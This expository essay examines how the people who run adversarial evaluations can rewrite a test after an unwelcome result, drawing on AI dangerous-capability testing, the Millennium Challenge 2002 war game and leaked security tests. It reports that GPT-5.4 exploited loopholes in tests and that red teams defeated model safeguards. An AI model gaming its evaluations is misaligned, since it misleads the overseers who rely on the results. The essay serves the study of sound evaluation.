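# Protecting adversarial evaluations of AI from changes to the rules

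## Adversarial tests and the people who set their rules

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which people or systems try to make the thing tested fail or show a dangerous ability. The organization that runs the test often would prefer a pass. Militaries run such tests on their plans and equipment, companies on their computer networks, and AI developers on new models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists the decisions that safety tests inform at that company, including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. An organization that dislikes a result can fix what failed or change the test. These responses can be hard to tell apart because tests do contain mistakes that someone has to correct.

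### Four roles

Computer security has standard names for the groups involved in an adversarial test, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them in a glossary. The entry *Red Team Blue Team Approach* describes a red team that has permission to imitate an adversary's attack and a blue team that defends against it, under rules that a neutral group helps to set and monitor. Under a separate entry, *White Team*, the neutral group referees, enforces the rules, scores the teams and helps to choose the metrics, and afterwards it normally draws the lessons and circulates the results. The equivalent in military exercises is the white cell, the controllers who run the exercise and rule on outcomes. Anyone with all those duties could decide the outcome without interfering with either team, which is why the long dispute over Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war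 game, is mostly about its controllers.

An adversarial evaluation of AI has four roles. The tested party is the model and the company that built it. The red team attacks the model or tries to draw a dangerous ability out of it. The controller designs the test, runs it and rules on what happened. The decision-maker uses the result to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

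Several kinds of organization supply red teams. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial auditing as one way the company tests its own models. Governments also do some of this work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a single pattern that defeated them across a set of malicious cybersecurity requests. OpenAI had supplied the requests, so the company being tested wrote part of the test. The security firm Gray Swan is both red team and controller for its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies, including the four groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

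But the decision-maker is usually the developer, who often holds the other roles as well. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. They say this is because the companies hold the models, data and logs that any serious test needs. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent evaluation and so have a stake in the argument, but the companies' own announcements fit their description.

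One such announcement is OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026. OpenAI held all four roles: it built the model, wrote the policy that defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, ran additional evaluations, and concluded that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. That conclusion was inconvenient for the company, so holding every role does not guarantee a flattering verdict. But outsiders have little way of knowing how close the decision was or how the company would have interpreted slightly weaker evidence.

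### What a dangerous-capability evaluation measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm. A propensity test instead examines how a model tends to behave when someone makes a request. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still be capable of helping.

An easy way to test whether a chatbot could help an untrained person carry out hazardous laboratory work is to give it a multiple-choice exam in virology. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, explains the weakness of this test with a geography question. It is easier to pick the capital of Laos from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane than to name it from memory. A high score on the exam is evidence of a narrower ability than guiding a beginner through a failed experiment.

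The expensive way to measure how much AI helps beginners with biology is to put them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked through five tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them either the internet with AI tools blocked, or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) turned off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

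The result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The trial separated the roles unusually well. The novices stood in for the adversary, and the research organization Active Site acted as controller. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them on parts of the design, but neither had authority over it.

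### Elicitation

A model does not show everything it can do on the first request. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out its full ability by rewording prompts, supplying tools, allowing more time to reason or training it further on the task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that evaluators who do this badly can significantly misestimate a model's abilities. In a test for dangerous abilities, the error tends to make the model look safer than it is, because a tester who gives up early reports the same lack of dangerous behavior as one whose model lacks the ability.

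When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the amount of text a model could process in its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. OpenAI, which cites this result, calls an avoidable failure to draw out a model's full abilities a measurement failure, and advises evaluators to present such scores as a lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which the method of drawing out a model's abilities mattered much more than the model version on certain multi-step tasks.

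Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the point in numbers. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one try of a test draws harmful behavior from a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After *n* independent tries with no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ.

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, a single clean try cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of their previous value. Now suppose a fixed list of 520 prompts elicits harmful output from the dangerous model once in a thousand tries and from the acceptable one half as often. A clean run through the whole list multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they show that lazy elicitation brings *q*₁ down toward *q*₀ and makes a clean result nearly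 uninformative, even though the result would look the same in a report.

Testers can also overestimate a model's capabilities. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, the score will be too high, so the government network advises them to set aside separate questions for the final run. Using more resources than any real attacker would have also exaggerates the danger. How much effort is enough therefore depends on which attackers the developer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources of the attackers it considers. The assessors gave that passage 75%, partly because the company had not specified those resources.

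*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a more relaxed view. It accepts easy tests or weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This is sensible for models that are plainly far from dangerous, but it requires the developer to know when a threshold is near, and weak tests are bad at detecting that.

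Weak elicitation also limited the novice trial. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they report that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written prompts much worse.

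### Thresholds and the documents around them

A threshold is the stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Developers publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks, which also state what the developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary.

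A system card is the document that a developer publishes about a particular model, with the results of its safety tests.

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's reports include the reasoning behind its decisions to go ahead. In certain cases, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the trust has also had the power to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

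### What a controller can change

A controller can change a test's rules of play, number of attempts, scoring, and criteria for success. Kaur argues that a measured rate of harm depends on the combination of model, elicitation, scoring, assumed threat and sampling, so the rate can change even when the model stays the same. The novice trial is a useful example because its researchers were careful and recorded what they did.

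The rules of play set what each side may use and do. In the trial, participants could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not study the tasks at home. The researchers changed the AI group's resources partway through by adding two newly released models in August. In tests of AI agents, the most important rule may be the choice of harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts available, so a controller who chose a harness without this feature would have recorded weaker performance.

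The trial allowed unlimited attempts within its eight weeks. Other tests report the outcome of one attempt, where a small figure can mislead. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of succeeding within one attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried fifty times would get through about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this only illustrates how much the result can depend on whether a controller allows one attempt or fifty.

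A test's result depends on which successes count and what is scored. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests and the harm in the answers it does give. Scoring only knowledge overstates the risk from a model that knows a great deal but refuses to share it, while scoring only refusals understates the risk from one that refuses nearly everything but gives usable instructions when it does answer.

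Scoring can also change the explanation of a result. In the cloning task of the novice trial, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual assembly look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones. They recoded the step by what people used in their last attempt, and only 29 had both the right fragments and the right method. The 12 successes are 41% of 29, compared with 21% of 56. On the second count, bad advice from the models explains much more of the failure, and beginners' clumsiness explains less.

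The success criterion determines which results pass and which fail. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome before participants began, and on that measure AI made no detectable difference. If they had instead chosen success at growing cells among people who attended nearly every session, they would have reported a significant benefit (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without). They also changed some criteria after the study began. On the second day they added an easier standard for measuring liquids, because few participants were passing and the rest could not go on to the next tasks. After the laboratory work ended, they lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, citing the limits of the materials they had supplied. They made that change before anyone analyzing the data knew which participants had used AI.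 A controller who knew could have made the same change and given the same technical reason.

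## Millennium Challenge 2002 and its scripted ending

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which worked on getting the American services to fight together, ran the war game Millennium Challenge 2002 from July 24 to August 15, 2002. Early on, the team playing the enemy sank 19 American ships in the simulation, and the controllers put most of them back. From the sixth day, the controllers also took over the enemy's decisions and steered the exercise to an American victory. They knew which side each of their rulings would help. The organizers had a fairly good reason for restoring the ships and a much weaker one for scripting what followed, though popular accounts tend to merge the two acts into one story of a rigged game.

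### Purpose and promises

Congress ordered an exercise to explore the "critical war fighting challenges" American forces would face after 2010, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). Zenko drew on the command's final report and interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Congress wanted live troops as well as simulation, and that demand later shaped many of the controllers' choices. Planning took two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* put the cost at $250 million, and about 13,500 people took part at nine live sites and 17 simulation sites. The command linked 42 computer models from the different services to produce a single simulated battle.

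The scenario was set in 2007. The blue team, 350 people under Army Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, had to secure shipping lanes in the Gulf and eliminate an enemy's weapons of mass destruction. The red team was 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, who played a rogue commander in a country resembling Iran or Iraq. Gary Luck, a retired Army general, led the white cell. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally picked Van Riper, partly because he thought him a "devious sort of guy".

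Millennium Challenge 2002 mainly tested "rapid decisive operations", the theory that better information and faster planning would let American forces finish in weeks what then took months. The theory relied on effects-based operations, which meant choosing military, economic and diplomatic pressure for its effect on the enemy as a whole. It also relied on operational net assessment, a database and a way of working that were supposed to show commanders how the enemy would react. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the results to affect doctrine, training and organization "like nothing else we've ever done", as quoted in Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002).

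The command's analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the main concept, according to a passage Van Riper copied into his August 12 memorandum for the command, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). Before the exercise, Kernan said he expected some of the things under test to fail, as DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* reported. But the plan's definition did not include rejecting the concept, so almost any outcome would have counted as a success.

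Van Riper had a reason to distrust the controllers. In Unified Vision 2001, an earlier game run by the same command, he had led a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. At a crucial point, the controllers told him that the United States had destroyed all of them. Blue's commander had never known where the missiles were, but the controllers assumed that future American sensors would have found them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the game had corroborated effects-based operations. Zenko writes that when Van Riper complained, the command promised him that the next year's exercise would be free play and honest.

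Free play means that each side chooses its own actions within rules fixed beforehand. Kernan repeated the promise in public on July 18, 2002, six days before the exercise began. "The OPFOR [opposing force] has the ability to win here," he told reporters, according to an *Army Times* report that the blog Fabius Maximus (2008) reproduced.

War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* describes a rehearsal that should have warned the command that blue might lose, and says the organizers ignored the results. It also accuses the command of getting rid of independent analysts and having its own staff supply more favorable answers.

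### The strike on the fleet

The controllers had limited red before play began. Van Riper wanted to use the gap before the opening day to lay mines and fire on arriving American ships from unmarked merchant vessels. The controllers refused because blue could not have adjusted its plans during that gap. As a result, blue's carrier group and the first of its amphibious ships were already inside the Gulf when play began. The controllers also barred red from starting any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning because they lacked the staff to run the game around the clock.

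Red had to justify each of its weapons in detail, while blue received several that the Pentagon did not expect to field by 2007, including an airborne laser. Van Riper calculated that blue fired 67 more missile-defense interceptors than could have existed, even if the first fifty of the newest type had arrived a year early. He told the command to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from blue's success at missile defense.

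Blue then sent red an ultimatum with eight demands, the last of which was surrender. Van Riper judged that red's government could not accept and that an American attack would follow. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of striking threats first, so he decided to strike blue first. On July 26 about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from blue. Judging by the dates in his memorandum, the attack came on July 27, the day the ultimatum expired.

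Red fired missiles from ground launchers, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. Speedboats packed with explosives attacked at the same time. The volume of missiles overwhelmed the fleet's Aegis system, which tracks and intercepts them, and 19 ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Bell, the losing commander, said that red had "sunk my damn navy". Van Riper told Zenko that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

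Blue should have seen the attack coming, because an intelligence summary from July 15 had noted that red's flight training was consistent with an attempt to make missiles from ships and aircraft strike one valuable target almost simultaneously. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments and could see both sides' plans, watched blue's staff miss the signs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) records the two generals' answers to reporters on September 17. Cash said that operational net assessment was supposed to let blue see and know everything, and "obviously, it failed." He said Bell did sense the danger, but from conversations with other commanders. The strike therefore produced a finding about one of the main concepts within the first week.

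### Restoring the ships

Luck called Kernan and told him that Van Riper had "slimed all of the ships". Paratroopers at Fort Bragg, ships off San Diego and soldiers at a training center in the California desert were waiting to practice a forced landing, and without a fleet they had nothing to do in the scenario. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan told Zenko. He ordered the white cell to refloat the ships, and Bell used what he had learned to fend off red's later attacks.

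Restoring lost forces is common in large exercises, and even one of the reporters at the September briefing accepted the refloating as normal. Stopping a game on its fourth day wastes the time of thousands of people. Starting again doesn't erase the first result if everyone records that the fleet sank.

Van Riper's memorandum contains a table comparing the losses, ship by ship, with the ruling by the white cell, the exercise's controllers. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare had judged the damage from the simulated hits. The controllers ruled that only four ships had been destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and they listed several badly hit vessels as fully operational. According to the memorandum, they had worked backward from the "minimal ships needed" for blue to continue.

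Some accounts give another reason. *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, Jones's *Washington Post* article about the memorandum, reports that a controller decided the attack "wouldn't have happened" in real warfare. The controllers could restore ships because they needed them for the landing and still let the first result stand. But if they thought the attack was impossible, they were rejecting that result and owed everyone an explanation of what the simulation had got wrong.

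War gamers have long worried about rulings like this one. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) recalls a game that Japanese officers played before the Battle of Midway. Their simulated opponent sank several Japanese carriers, and the umpires canceled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation. Japan then lost carriers in the battle. The comparison only partly fits the 2002 exercise, because Kernan publicly admitted that the fleet had been sunk, answering "True, it was" when a reporter put it to him in September.

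### Taking over red's play

On July 29 the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders about red's operations directly to red's chief of staff. The stated reason was that blue had not created the conditions for its landing by force. Live troops were about to parachute and sail on a fixed schedule, and red's simulated defenses were still working.

Van Riper's memorandum quotes the controllers' messages at length. They are its strongest evidence because they do not depend on his judgment. One message covered each of red's air defense batteries. Several were to keep their radars on, which makes them easy to find, and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If the strikes failed to destroy them, the controllers would switch the batteries off during the night. In another message, the controllers concluded that a battery close to the paratroopers' route would probably have to be turned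 off as well. They also planned a safe corridor for the Marines past red's coastal missiles.

Zenko adds that the white cell told red to place its air defenses in the open and forbade it to fire on blue's C-130 transports or on the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft that the Marines did not yet have in service. Van Riper had expected to shoot down the V-22s easily because their large propellers show up well on radar. The released text of his memorandum has no order about the V-22, so that part rests on Zenko's account. The messages about radars and the flight route support the rest.

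Under the memorandum, American land forces could start combat during the night shift but red's could not. Jones omits both limits, writing that red's forces could not start combat but American forces could. The memorandum's rule was the third version of the night rules in three days. Van Riper thought the changes gave blue an advantage in certain circumstances but would barely affect the assessment of the concepts.

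Van Riper was much more worried about the ban on chemical weapons. On July 29 he announced that red would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not fit the personality written for red's commander. Van Riper replied in his memorandum that he was using the personality developed by J-9, the command's own experiments directorate, and that it clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons in this case. Cash, who ran that directorate, later repeated the objection that Van Riper had departed from the character.

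When red asked again on August 1, the controllers said blue's reply would require a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. In September Kernan gave reporters a third explanation, that the landing could not wait for the chemicals to clear. All three may have been true, but it is hard to know which one decided the matter.

The controllers scripted more of the exercise in August. Blue could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, so on August 5 the controllers ordered red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue had also failed to find red's commander in the simulation. The controllers scripted his location each day from August 5 until his planned death in a special operations raid on August 9. Also on August 5, blue bombed a chemical weapons site, and the controllers ruled that the bombs had worked perfectly and caused no casualties. But in September, Kernan said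 that what seems to be the same strike would have caused "horrific" civilian casualties, and Cash said they should never have allowed it.

The public case for the new concepts may have included one scripted operation. At a review on August 1, Blue's commander praised a special operations raid as evidence that operational net assessment worked. According to the memorandum, the intelligence for the raid came from a cell inside the control group, and the staff afterwards reverse-engineered the plan to connect it to the assessment's database. At the September briefing, Cash told a similar story without mentioning any help from the controllers. He said operational net assessment had persuaded a commander to go after a few individuals instead of launching a conventional attack.

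### Van Riper's withdrawal and his memorandum

Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him he was "playing out of character". Van Riper then told the red team to follow the chief of staff's orders, stepped down as commander six days into the exercise, and stayed as an adviser for the remaining 17 days. Orders had already begun to bypass him, so he had mostly lost command before he stepped down.

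He wrote the memorandum with three days of the exercise left. Each entry describes an event, usually gives the controllers' reason for it, and ends by rating how much the event would distort the assessment of the concepts. The ratings are more measured than his later interviews, in which he called the exercise a sham. For example, he expected the lack of a skeptical press in the game to have only a minor effect, and the loss of a "thinking and adaptive" enemy after July 29 to have a very significant one. He concluded that the controllers had fixed the outcome by July 31 at the latest and that the command could honestly present the exercise only as training that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures.

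He wrote that the scripted surrender on the islands might mean that the designers had made red too strong, that operational net assessment had failed to direct blue's attacks, or that the simulation had left red with more forces than it should have had. The last possibility would partly excuse the controllers.

The memorandum is still one participant's account. Its writer, Van Riper, was a prominent skeptic of the new concepts before the exercise, and Zenko thinks he set out to expose their weaknesses by winning. Van Riper also saw little of what blue did. He complained that blue had made almost no attempt at propaganda or persuasion, but noted that the controllers later told him about numerous efforts that had never reached red.

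He gave six copies to the command's leaders and told Zenko that he never received any feedback. He had also e-mailed colleagues before the exercise ended, because after Unified Vision he did not want the command to use his name again to endorse a failed concept. Someone passed the e-mail to *Army Times*. In it, he had written that the exercise was "almost entirely scripted to ensure a Blue 'win'", a line that Slate later quoted.

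### The organizers' case

The organizers' best argument is that they were short of time. Kernan explained in the U.S. Department of Defense briefing that the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because the military needed them for real operations. In June the Army had deployed blue's intended headquarters to Afghanistan, and its replacement had less than two weeks to prepare. In a real war, an American commander who faced nerve agent at the landing site or working missile batteries along the flight route would wait or go somewhere else, but blue could do neither. So when red made the landing too dangerous, the controllers could either cancel an event that Congress had required or remove the danger.

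Kernan also argued that people had mistaken an experiment, which tests an idea, for an exercise, which tests trained units against known standards. He did not much care who won. In one episode the controllers forced blue into a hurried raid to find out whether its commanders could gather intelligence and plan quickly enough. Kernan said that whether blue won the raid did not matter. By September he regretted having used the words "free play".

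This argument holds for only some of the ideas under test. Even without an enemy free to act, the command could learn whether a general could run a landing from an aircraft, or whether officers in different services shared information better over a common network. But once the controllers were making the opponent's decisions, the command could not learn whether blue could predict and outpace an opponent.

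The simulation also had faults. The live ships had to stay in narrow lanes near the coast to avoid commercial traffic. When the computers matched the simulated fleet to the real one, they moved it from over the horizon to just off the enemy's shore. "And that's about the time he attacked," Kernan said. The Navy's model was also built for war on the open sea. In crowded waters, the simulated ships' automatic defenses started shooting at commercial traffic, so the controllers turned them off.

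Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, puts the most weight on these flaws. It argues that red won because of two computer bugs, that refusing to reset the game would have been "horrifically stupid", and that Van Riper exploited the artificial starting conditions instead of playing an enemy commander. The post also repeats a naval analyst's claim that Van Riper made up the forces he needed, though the blogger considers this slightly less plausible and found no way to settle what happened.

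Kernan said that Van Riper was not privy to some of the limits on aircraft and shipping, but a few minutes later he said that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things". Van Riper wrote that technicians had cut his computer off from blue's and the controllers' data, but an experienced general could still have guessed the timetable.

The flaws were real, and they weaken any claim that 19 ships would have sunk in an actual war, though it is unclear by how much. Van Riper's memorandum describes one partial check. After the strike, someone discovered that the linked models had prevented some of blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired naval officer recounted the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, and this restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The recount did not test the effects of the fleet's position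 or its disabled defenses, which could have been much larger. When a reporter asked in September whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, Kernan said he had not had a chance to assess what happened. The command could have learned a good deal by rerunning the attack in simulation with the fleet over the horizon and its defenses on.

The bugs do not explain why blue's staff failed to see the attack coming, even if they explain every lost ship. Cash said he already knew about the modeling problems, but he still counted the staff's surprise as a failure of the concepts. The bugs also have little bearing on the scripting, which the controllers at first justified by the schedule of the landing. By August 5 their reason had changed, and they scripted the surrender so that blue could concentrate its planning on two islands instead of four.

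### The command's own report

The 752-page final report of U.S. Joint Forces Command opens by calling the exercise a "major milestone" and the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date. On the disputed points, though, the report supports Van Riper's account more than that of the officials who answered him in 2002.

The report partly supports the organizers on time and artificiality. Zenko found that the command acknowledged significant limitations built into the game. The report gives them less support on the simulation flaws. Naval Gazing concedes that it does not mention the flaws as the cause of the fleet's loss, and according to Zenko, the command attributed blue's surprise largely to blue's reliance on familiar American tactics. The report does play down the defeat, describing it as only "moderately unsuccessful", as quoted by Jones.

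The command also conceded that the early rule changes had caused confusion and had "potentially provided the blue team operational advantages", which is close to what Van Riper had written about the night rules. It wrote that it had constrained red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory".

When *Army Times* published Van Riper's charges in August 2002, senior officers publicly insisted that the exercise had validated all 11 major concepts, according to Zenko. Kernan's deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that anyone had "cooked" the books. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he absolutely believed that no one had rigged the game. The trade magazine SIGNAL reported that the exercise had "tested and validated" the new concepts.

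By September 17, Kernan was more careful. He said that only two of the four main concepts were going forward as "sort of certified", that effects-based operations needed more work, and that the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet. By elimination, the two were a standing headquarters team and a group for coordinating with civilian agencies. Both are ways of organizing people, and the scripting probably affected the evidence for them least. The command therefore did not endorse every concept, although Kernan still predicted that effects-based operations would become the way the country fought.

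Other claims of success are harder to accept. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, according to the general in charge of blue's air forces, stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defenses. The magazine did not mention that some of those defenses had orders from July 29 to leave their radars on and wait for blue to hit them.

### When the documents became public

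Accounts disagree about when the command's report was released, but 2012 is the better-supported date. In the same article, Zenko writes both that the report became public only in 2010 and that the command did not release it for ten years, which would mean 2012. Jones, who specializes in requests for government records, gives 2012. The copy in the Defense Department's online reading room carries the freedom-of-information case number 12-F-0344, which also suggests 2012.

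Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "after-action report", which writers use for two documents. Zenko uses it for the command's 752-page report, while the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024) uses it for Van Riper's memorandum, which stayed secret for much longer. Jones requested the memorandum in 2013, while he was working at the archive, a nonprofit that campaigns for the release of government records. Five government bodies reviewed it, and the Pentagon released it in 2024 with some passages blacked out.

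In September 2002 a reporter asked Kernan to publish the memorandum, since Van Riper thought censors would need to remove very little. Kernan replied that he had to brief the defense secretary first and that the parts that could be declassified eventually would be. Van Riper told Jones that the Pentagon could have released the memorandum the next day with the deletions it finally made.

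## When a rerun or a rule change is legitimate

Rewriting a test means changing its rules, scoring or success criterion because of an unwelcome result, whether known or expected. The people making the change would have left the test alone if the result had been welcome. This is hard to prove because it concerns what they would have done in a case that never arose. People usually look for faults in a test because a result surprised them, and a real fault found this way is still a legitimate reason for a change. A change is rewriting if there would have been no reason for it without the unwelcome result.

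### The war game before Midway

From May 1 to 4, 1942, senior Japanese officers played through their plan for the Midway campaign aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the admiral hosting the game, ran it and served as chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) retells the best-known episode. The player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice that gave nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three because he did not believe the Americans would be so aggressive and he trusted the carriers to defend themselves. His ruling saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* stayed sunk at first but was back in a later game about the next operation.

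Some official accounts go further, such as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, which says the American player did exactly what Admiral Nimitz did a month later and the umpire ruled it "impossible". But the story of the overruled dice comes from a single witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, the pilot who led the attack on Pearl Harbor and who published his version in 1951. No records of the game survive. Rob Doane, the museum's curator, notes that official records contradict Fuchida on other points, including his claim that Japanese aircraft were minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived. HistoryNet's review of *Shattered Sword*, a 2005 history by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, lists Fuchida's book as one of only three sources behind most American accounts of the Japanese side. Parshall and Tully no longer trust Fuchida but still dismiss the game as "four days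 of scripted silliness". The ruling on the carriers is possible but unconfirmed.

Doane also thinks the ruling was sound. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude and hit nothing. That inaccuracy would have been a good reason to reduce the hits, but it reportedly wasn't Ugaki's reason. The organizers could have written a rule for it before the game began and applied it to Japanese bombers too. Ugaki's confidence that the carriers could defend themselves was part of what the game was supposed to test. If the story is true, he rewrote the result, even though three hits was closer than nine to what the B-17s achieved. Dive bombers destroyed *Akagi*, *Kaga* and a third carrier on the first day of the battle.

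### Repairing, leaking and ignoring

A repair makes a test follow its existing rules. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes one on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. In one of its benchmarks, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, and the software grades the conversation only when it formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped in a way that did not count as an ending, so the software graded only 51% of its conversations and recorded the rest as failures. For an agent written for the benchmark, it graded 98%. Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the saved conversations without running any agent again. On the tasks that involved the reservation database, the general agent's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the two agents. Most of the gain came from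 tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database untouched, which is arguably a weakness in the rule, but Liu did not change it.

A leak also leaves the rules unchanged, but it gives the people being tested information they are not supposed to have. On June 26, 2003, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defended the site against simulated attackers in four scenarios. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, so the site manager became suspicious when they won all four. *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, found that two of the guards had watched the simulations the day before. Both denied that this had influenced them. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and said nobody should rely on them.

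Several current and former guards told the inspectors that managers had been passing on such information since the mid-1980s, including which wall the attackers would come through. The inspectors believed them but found no documents to support or refute the claim, and the two employees witnesses named denied it. The inspector general's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes another leak at the same plant in 2012, during an inspection that followed a real security breach. The government had e-mailed the test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to the guard company. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that shift captains and their subordinates treated it as a "training aid". Employees said they had not noticed the heading that identified it as a test key.

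Rescoring cannot undo a leak, because the guards cannot unlearn the scenarios. The organizers have to write a new test or drop the result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes an AI case in which one of the agents supplied with the airline benchmark had actual test tasks among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after they had finished evaluating the agent, and they dropped it from their analysis.

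Officials who ignore a sound result leave the test itself unchanged. In September 1964 American officials played Sigma II-64, a war game about Vietnam that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, designed and umpired. The blue team included McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The umpires ruled that blue's aircraft had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the original list, but that infiltration into the South continued. The game suggested that bombing would stiffen North Vietnam's will to resist. The next year the United States began Operation Rolling Thunder, a gradually escalating bombing campaign. President Johnson may have had reasons to discount the result, and one game is not a forecast. The game's final report preserved the finding, so anyone can still compare it with the decision to bomb.

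### The argument against any rerun

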